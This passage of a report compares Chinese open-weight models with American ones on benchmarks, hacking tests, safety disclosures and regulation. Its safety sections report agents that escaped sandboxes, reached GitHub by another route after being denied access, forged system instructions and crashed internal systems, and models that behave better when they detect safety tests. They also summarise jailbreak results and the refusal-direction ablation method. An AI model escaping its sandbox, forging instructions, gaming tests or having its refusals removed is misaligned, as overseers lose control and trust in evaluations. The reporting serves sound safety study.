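| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

To combine such results, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that

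probability that model i solves task j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results, with equal weight for each of the five fields. It reports ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4-Pro means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

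CAISI judged V4-Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be comparable to GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. On hacking tasks alone, GLM-5.2 did better, matching Opus 4.6, which was released about four months before it.

### The British tests and the joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives a lag of four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. One of the institute's two kinds of test consisted of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from problems for technical people with little knowledge of security to problems for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best American models released four months before it, and V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months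 before it.

The other kind of test was an attack on a simulated company network. The one UK AISI describes in detail, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not a leading model even then. The upper figure of seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro was further behind on this test.

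UK AISI limited every attempt to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's advertised price. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts will not help much if V4-Pro always gets stuck at the same step, but they could help a great deal with a model that occasionally succeeds.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before its weights were released, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven out of ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty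 for setting off alarms, so even K3's successful attempt is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

The other test was ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. In a separate incident, K3 escaped a test environment the British institute had developed and reached information outside it, according to a security firm cited in Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

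### Why estimates of the lag differ

Most of these estimates use the same basic calculation, which yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes as

gap = D − T.

D is the open model's release date, and T is the date a closed model first scored at least as well. The calculation can give very different answers for the same model.

| Model | Measurement | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
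|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek's published scores, as CAISI reads them | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
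| V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| V4-Pro | The Last Ones (UK AISI) | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| V4-Pro | All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 |

DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. According to leaked minutes, Liang Wenfeng told investors the gap was 12 to 18 months, though he may have been considering more than test scores. Tang Jie, who helped found Z.ai, has said that the gap with America may not have narrowed, even though saying so doesn't help his company's marketing.

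The best-known general estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into an index. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. These averages include open-weight models from every country. The October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The lag was about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built furniture.

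The choice of tasks explains much of the spread. V4-Pro is nearly level with GPT-5.5 on school maths, and an index made mostly of such problems would show almost no gap. CAISI's average gives a fifth of the weight each to hacking and abstract puzzles, two of V4-Pro's worst fields.

A lag is measured from the first American model to reach the same score, so it doesn't show how far ahead the newest one is. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, which put it only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same version. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months compares open models with American ones released by February 2026. In April, the institute measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and defenders can't use the earlier comparison to predict how soon an open model will match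 those two.

Testers disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing, partly because they measure it differently. CAISI's chart for V4-Pro shows the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, showed a fairly steady gap. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking was shorter than in 2025, when it was between six and ten months. When American progress speeds up, a Chinese model can be further behind in points but fewer months behind, because American models passed its level more recently. CAISI's chart measures the gap in points and UK AISI's figures measure it in months, so both could be right.

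Release dates cause another problem, because companies may finish a model long before they release it. If h is the time each country's developers hold a finished model before release, then

lag in development = lag in release + h(US) − h(China).

Suppose the measured lag is six months, and American companies hold their models for four months before release while Chinese companies hold theirs for one. The Chinese developers would then be nine months behind. If the holding times were reversed, they would be three months behind. Nobody outside the companies knows these times, and an error of a few months in estimating them could matter as much as the choice of benchmark.

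### Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro in October 2026, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* claimed that the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". The main example was Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, on which K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 66.4 and GPT-6 Astra 58.2.

ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's full set of scores, which are more mixed. K3.1 Pro beat all the American models on two of the nine coding tests that include at least one. It scored 31.5 per cent on Program Bench, less than half of Opus 5.5's 65.0. It led on about half of the agent tests, but on only one of nine tests of reasoning, knowledge and images without tools.

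Two models can even rank in opposite orders on the same questions, depending on whether they can use tools such as web search. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, K3.1 Pro scored 70.0 per cent with tools and Astra scored 57.2. Without tools, K3.1 Pro scored 51.1 and Astra 53.6. A company could therefore mislead readers by publishing only the scores with tools, even though those scores are accurate.

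Agent Arena independently ranks models by how they perform when people use them for real work, including whether users confirm that a task is finished, complain, or have to correct the model. It uses a randomised method to estimate how much better or worse than average each model does. From more than 17,500 sessions, it ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall. K3.1 Pro did 5.1 per cent better than average, compared with 0.9 per cent for K3.

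So Moonshot had good reason to claim that K3.1 Pro was a large improvement on K3 and led the open models. Its claim that the model is close to the best closed models holds on some benchmarks but is harder to reconcile with 13th place on Agent Arena, which reflects actual use. Agent Arena isn't a pure measure of ability either, since users may complain about a model's manner as well as its mistakes, but Moonshot had no control over which tasks they chose.

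The hacking scores are easier to misread because they depend on the test setup. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 gives it 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment two weeks later gives it 24. Moonshot reported 74.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, and the two governments had measured 32 per cent for K3, but with a different setup. Neither institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro, so it is unknown how much of the apparent jump in three months is real.

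### Contamination and the interests of the testers

A model's training data may include a test's questions, a problem called contamination. A developer can also tune a model to a popular benchmark by training it on thousands of similar problems. Either can raise the model's score by more than it improves the model at other work. Outsiders can't tell whether either has happened from what developers disclose about their training data, so they look for signs of contamination by comparing a model's scores on public and private benchmarks.

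*How far behind are open models* estimates, across many models, that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 look similar. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. In CAISI's tests, it was six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. On PortBench, it also did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

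Contamination is one possible explanation, but another is that SWE-Bench Verified has become too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones, and PortBench separates them better. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, almost the same as V4-Pro's 74 and 44. If contamination or tuning raised V4-Pro's public score, it probably raised GPT-5.4 mini's too. The scores don't show that DeepSeek cheated, but they do show that public benchmarks understate how far V4-Pro trails the best models.

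CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score for V4-Pro, so there is no sign that DeepSeek invented that result. DeepSeek's scores imply a lag of two months and CAISI estimates eight, largely because they used different tests. DeepSeek selected the tests in its report, while CAISI says it committed to its set before seeing the results.

CAISI has interests of its own. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and when it published its first results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder suspected a political agenda behind the finding on V4-Pro. PortBench is private, so nobody else can check those scores, and a government that wanted to make Chinese models look weak could choose private tests that did so.

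CAISI has nevertheless published results that don't help the administration. It found V4-Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, after reporting in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. It also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, ahead of any from an American company. The British institute's results are broadly similar, although the two institutes work together and are not fully independent of each other. A sceptical government can download the same weights and run its own private tests, which is a better safeguard than trusting either institute.

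### Whether the published models are the best ones

Chinese companies usually publish the weights soon after opening the API, if they publish them at all. The delay was about 11 days for K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai promised GLM-5.3's weights within two weeks. Delays this short make little difference to a lag of several months.

Models whose weights companies never publish, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and ByteDance's main models, matter more. Testers can still query them through an API, as they do with closed American models, but without the advantages of having the weights.

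Even companies that publish their best finished model have other versions they don't publish. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot reported that a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the restrictions on hacking data solved 90.5 per cent of the problems in one internal test, against 81 per cent for the published model. DeepSeek did not release the specialist models it used to train V4, some of which may be better than V4 in their own fields. Any company working on its next model also has checkpoints of it, some of which may already be better than its last release. K3.1 Pro, for example, must have existed in some form before October, while testers were still studying K3.

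None of this is evidence of a secret Chinese model far ahead of the published ones. The companies compete hard for customers and investors, and most would lose money by leaving a much better model unused for long. American developers also have unreleased models, so leaving such models out distorts the comparison between the countries less than it distorts the estimate for either country alone.

Testing the weights gives a fairly firm lower bound on Chinese capability. By mid-2026, at least one Chinese developer had a model that roughly matched the best American models from six months earlier on CAISI's overall measure, and those from four to seven months earlier at hacking. Further training could raise that bound, and a government could find out by how much by giving its testers a fixed amount of compute to improve each model before measuring it.

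To find out about unreleased models, testers would have to run the same benchmarks on a company's best internal checkpoint and see dated records of when it finished training. In a partial precedent, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with some safeguards switched off. The public can't use those versions, so the companies presumably helped. No Chinese company is known to have given either institute similar access, so for now both governments know the Chinese models mainly from files anyone can download.

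## What the releases show about safety practice

Outsiders can run a Chinese open-weight model to measure how readily it helps with dangerous requests, but they depend on the developer to disclose what safety work it did before release. The four main companies had published little about that work until autumn 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba described how they had limited their newest models' hacking abilities.

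### Safety in the R1 paper and later reports

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, had little about safety. DeepSeek mentioned that rewarding harmless answers in the last stage of training made the model refuse some factual questions in Chinese, which lowered one test score. During peer review at *Nature*, the company added a safety assessment. It judged R1 on its own to be moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much safer when combined with the "risk control system" that screens conversations on DeepSeek's service. People who download R1 don't get this filter and would have to build their own. DeepSeek also acknowledged that these users could train away the model's protections.

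DeepSeek's own technical papers report a jailbreaking rate for its model up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.) The project, which studies Chinese media, also tested DeepSeek's website, where the filter was presumably running. Its researchers took about five minutes to get instructions for making fentanyl, explosives and anthrax. They didn't say how many attempts failed, so the test doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but the filter evidently did not stop a simple one.

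DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it evaluates their safety and has people attack them before release, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Outsiders can't connect such a statement to any particular model. SemiAnalysis therefore looked for safety results tied to specific models in the model cards, launch notes and technical reports for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had one by launch. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure at all.

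The 3.6 per cent figure understates how much the companies disclose about their main models. SemiAnalysis counted every size and version separately and did not extend a flagship's results to its smaller versions. A company that published thorough tests of one flagship but none of its nine smaller variants would score 10 per cent. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American developers and warned that finding no result does not prove a company did no test.

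Its more useful finding was that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. By contrast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for questions about each of five stages in creating a biological threat, for virology problems and for mistakes made in real laboratories. The card also says that OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records.

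The American Security Project, a think tank, found a similar difference in December 2025. Its *ASP AI Imperative 2030 Report Reveals Divide Between US and China* reported that roughly 80 per cent of leading American AI companies published information about new risks, while none of the top fifteen Chinese companies published an equivalent report. But the think tank chose the Chinese companies by market capitalisation, which probably left out DeepSeek and Moonshot because neither was listed on a stock exchange.

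### What the reports admit about agents

Chinese developers have been more forthcoming about agents that misbehave during training. The usual cause is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviewed the technical papers Chinese laboratories published in 2026. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported that agents had used the network access in their sandboxes (closed-off test environments) to look for answers elsewhere, including on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DeepSeek gave the most detail, reporting that its model reached GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some internal systems.

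Moonshot's account was less complete. It said that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed the company's training systems, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively", but it did not mention that K3 tended to leave its sandbox to look for answers. An outside test revealed this tendency in August 2026, when the American start-up Frontier Security ran K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to GitHub and some other sites, and the model went straight to GitHub.

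In a September paper, Alibaba's AI group tested its own Qwen3.8 and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai for the same behaviour. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure whether any attempt succeeded. None of the Chinese papers describes a model breaking through a properly secured sandbox or damaging another organisation's systems. Colville thinks the papers are a poor substitute for incident reports because the laboratories and the Chinese leadership decide what the papers include.

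### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot described a safety measure and quantified its effect. While developing K3.1 Pro, the company found that material about hacking had become mixed into mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training, and into reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both stages and kept general coding data, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

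Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills on an internal set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts, 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and 33.3 per cent for K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

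Filtering training data suits open weights better than the more common approach of training a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training mostly leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights and teaches the model not to use it when asked. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces none of these controls and can also remove the refusals.

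Arditi and colleagues showed how easy this is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a model's internal activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction r̂ in the model's internal space that is strongly active when it refuses. They then replaced each matrix W that feeds into the model's main stream of activations with

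W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW,

which deletes the part of the matrix's output that points along r̂. The edited models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities. The method requires no further training, and it worked on thirteen open models with up to 72 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen family.

A model that never learned a subject has no knowledge of it to unlock in this way. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering barely reduced the models' general abilities, and they still did poorly on questions about biological threats after further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. However, the models could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

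Moonshot's numbers suggest that filtering reduced hacking ability much less. Without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and filtering cut that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model failed 19 per cent of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 per cent, but it still solved more than twice as many as K3.

One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model must read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and test its guesses, and it also learns these skills by repairing software. Moonshot kept the coding data because customers pay for those skills. It also made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so filtering the data in later stages could not remove what K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training.

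An attacker could also restore some of the lost skill by training the model on hacking exercises. That would require good exercises and enough chips to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which a government or a large company could obtain but most criminals could not.

On this test, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already free to download, but the released version does not. That fits Moonshot's aim of not extending what open models can do, which may explain the filtering. Moonshot's restraint did little to hinder attackers, though, since they could already download DeepSeek's model, which was better at hacking than the released K3.1 Pro.

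Nobody outside Moonshot has checked these figures. Other laboratories can run the published model on their own tests, but they would need the unfiltered version to measure the effect of the filtering. Moonshot could let a government institute test both versions.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai

Alibaba announced similar filtering when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, reports that the company sorted its training data by the intent of each task, keeping material on finding and repairing flaws and removing material on attacks. During software engineering training, it checked whether the model's code was secure as well as whether it worked. It also added training data to strengthen protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

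Sorting by intent is hard because attackers and defenders both begin by looking for a flaw. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that Alibaba's own experts reviewed the result and concluded that the model had become substantially better at defence and significantly better protected against offensive use. According to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, Alibaba also said its internal tests had found no evidence that the model would greatly help users carry out dangerous tasks. Neither article gives a score like Moonshot's, so readers can't tell how much the filtering changed.

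Alibaba also needs the filtering less for Qwen4-Max, because the model is closed and the company can still block users or add filters. The smaller Qwen4 models it plans to release as open weights will be a better test of whether it takes the same care when it can't withdraw a model.

Tencent, a large internet company, limited the cybersecurity training of its Hy4 model to defensive purposes before releasing it in November. That month, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". In August, before Z.ai made GLM-5.3 open-weight, it had carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. The journalists Ding and Anderson, who reported these steps in Business Standard, did not describe any score or standard that GLM-5.3 had to meet.

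Z.ai also published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. Colville reports that the company later took the list off its website and now sends its findings to state vulnerability databases instead, so the work apparently continues, but outsiders can see less of it.

Ding and Anderson link the companies' caution to the Chinese government's October proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking networks. Z.ai's review came before that proposal, so regulation can't be the whole explanation. Companies had other reasons to worry. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called filtering a good balance between cost and effectiveness but said no current method could eliminate the risk.

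### What the latest flagships report

The table summarises the outside tests described above and what the four companies have disclosed about their recent flagship models. A dash means the accounts of the release give no result.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse | Deception or loss of control | Outside testing | Threshold for withholding a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
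| DeepSeek, V4 series | — | — | Incidents in training, including forged instructions | CAISI and UK AISI, after release | No safety framework as of June 2026 |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Internal tests found no great help with dangerous tasks | Internal review reported better protection | Sandbox test of the earlier Qwen3.8 | — | No safety framework as of June 2026 |
| Moonshot, K3.1 Pro | — | 81 per cent on internal test, 90.5 without filtering | System crashes while training K3 | Both institutes, on the earlier K3 | Aim of not extending the cyber frontier, with no score attached |
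| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | — | Security review, no score reported | Agents sought answers outside the sandbox | CAISI, on the earlier GLM-5.2 | No safety framework as of June 2026 |

The last column matters most to a government trying to predict what a company will release. In a safety framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities, the level at which each becomes unacceptable, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. Moonshot's aim resembles such a rule, but the company did not specify which test it would use to locate the frontier, or whether it would withhold a model if filtering did not weaken it enough. Moonshot could also release a stronger model under this aim if another developer released a stronger open model first.

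American frameworks are firmer than this, but weaker than they appear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model becomes too dangerous. It also criticises thresholds for rarely including numbers.

### Independent tests and the AI Safety Index

Outsiders have been testing the models' refusals since R1 came out. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated attack to try 50 harmful prompts on R1, which blocked none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview let through 26 per cent, but Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, let through 96 per cent, so the result was not unique to Chinese models. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, later judged in its *AI Safety Newsletter #67* that DeepSeek-V3.2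 had a poor safety profile. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models it had tested, but GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

Some of the most direct work on severe risks comes from Chinese organisations that don't sell these models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) places models in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk. Developers should strengthen protections for a model in the yellow zone and suspend development or use of one in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models it tested, and said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed work on how an attacker might use the models.

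Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a platform for monitoring such risks across models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Moonshot's filtering that autumn was a further step against misuse, but removing hacking exercises does little to make a model follow its instructions or stay inside its sandbox.

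A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, a problem that tests of knowledge mostly don't have. Neo Research found that Chinese models were doing this, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, and more capable models have generally done so more often. A high refusal rate may therefore overstate how safe a model is in practice. Open weights help because researchers can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, but they still have to know which signs to look for.

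The best-known overall comparison is the index published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score. A score of 4.3 is an A+ and zero is an F.

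The table shows the overall scores and three of the six areas. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− |
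| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | — | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba each received an F for risk assessment, where the experts looked for evidence of dangerous-capability tests and outside review. Both received a C− for current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI and not far behind OpenAI. That grade depends more on safety benchmark results and the company's record of incidents. One reviewer thought Alibaba's benchmark results were stronger than expected. The two companies therefore look considerably better on how their models behave than on what they have published about testing them, while DeepSeek did poorly on both.

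The fall in all three Chinese scores is harder to interpret. The institute added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, to the current-harms area, and a new expert joined the panel. The experts also had less information about Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not answer the questionnaire, than about Z.ai, which did. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Some indicators also favour Western companies or those that share the institute's views. For example, a company gets credit for signing the European Union's code of practice and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence.

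Moonshot isn't in the index, even though it has published the clearest measurement of a safety measure by any of the four companies.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Chinese developers have promised more than they have published. In December 2024, DeepSeek and other companies signed commitments to red-team their models and be more open about their models' capabilities and limitations. Thirteen Chinese companies later signed a separate set of commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Neither set requires companies to release test results. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had gone further in May 2024 by joining Western companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had none in June 2026, so Z.ai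 had broken its promise to publish one.

Chinese law is much stricter about what a chatbot tells the public. A company that offers one in China must register it with the authorities, and a 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, describes how to test it. The standard lists 31 risks, mainly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

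These rules probably explain why CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. For its 3.6 per cent figure, SemiAnalysis counted results on harmful answers and refusals, which the rules require Chinese companies to test for before offering a chatbot to the public. The companies therefore have many more safety results of this kind than they publish, and they give them to the regulator.

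The California and European rules apply to more extreme dangers. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an estimated tenth of that compute, so the law would not apply to the model even if DeepSeek met the revenue threshold.

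The European Union sets a lower limit, presuming that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test for severe risks and reduce them, even if it publishes the weights. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risk. V4-Pro's estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is just under the limit, but the estimate leaves out most of the post-training. Whether these duties apply to DeepSeek may therefore depend on compute figures that the company has not published.

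### Testing for what Chinese regulators ask

Defenders of the Chinese companies can argue that Western critics are judging them by foreign standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a comparison of Chinese and foreign safety tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. CAICT found that foreign tests tend to emphasise severe risks and malicious users, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon. A company that follows official priorities would therefore spend most of its effort on content.

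CAICT runs its own tests with help from an industry alliance. In July 2025 it tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models and sorted them by risk, but it withheld most of the models' names, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Officials may know far more about these models than foreigners do. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index concluded that Chinese companies had stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators, because China has rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents.

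This is a good defence against the charge that Chinese companies do no safety testing, but a weaker one against the charge that they don't test for biology and hacking risks. CAICT's comparison shows that Chinese tests have not focused mainly on severe risks, so there is less reason to assume the companies have private results on them. An anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before a release without disclosing it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, the forum post that repeats the claim, puts the chance that DeepSeek's tests are as good as the best available at less than one in five.

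Official priorities are also changing. In September 2026 China published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers models that deceive their testers, hide abilities or acquire resources without permission. According to SemiAnalysis, the framework creates no binding duties tied to a model's capabilities. In November China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers. If those standards require tests for severe risks, companies could start doing much more safety work that outsiders can't see, as is already the case with their safety work on content.

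Companies have also published safety policies and results without waiting for a law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, a month before California's law took effect. They include Naver, from South Korea, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. Moonshot likewise published its results for the filtered and unfiltered versions of K3.1 Pro while the Chinese export rules were still a draft.

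## Commercial reasons to publish weights and to stop

Chinese developers publish weights mainly because it brings them attention and foreign users they would otherwise struggle to reach. They stop when they would rather be the only company selling the model. By late 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were still publishing the weights of their main models, while Alibaba had published the weights for one generation of its flagship and withheld them for the next.

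### What companies gain by publishing

Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who runs its overseas API business, said in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* that DeepSeek's R1 changed the company's mind. It showed that a developer could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API. Li said a company needs to expand the market first and then take a share of it.

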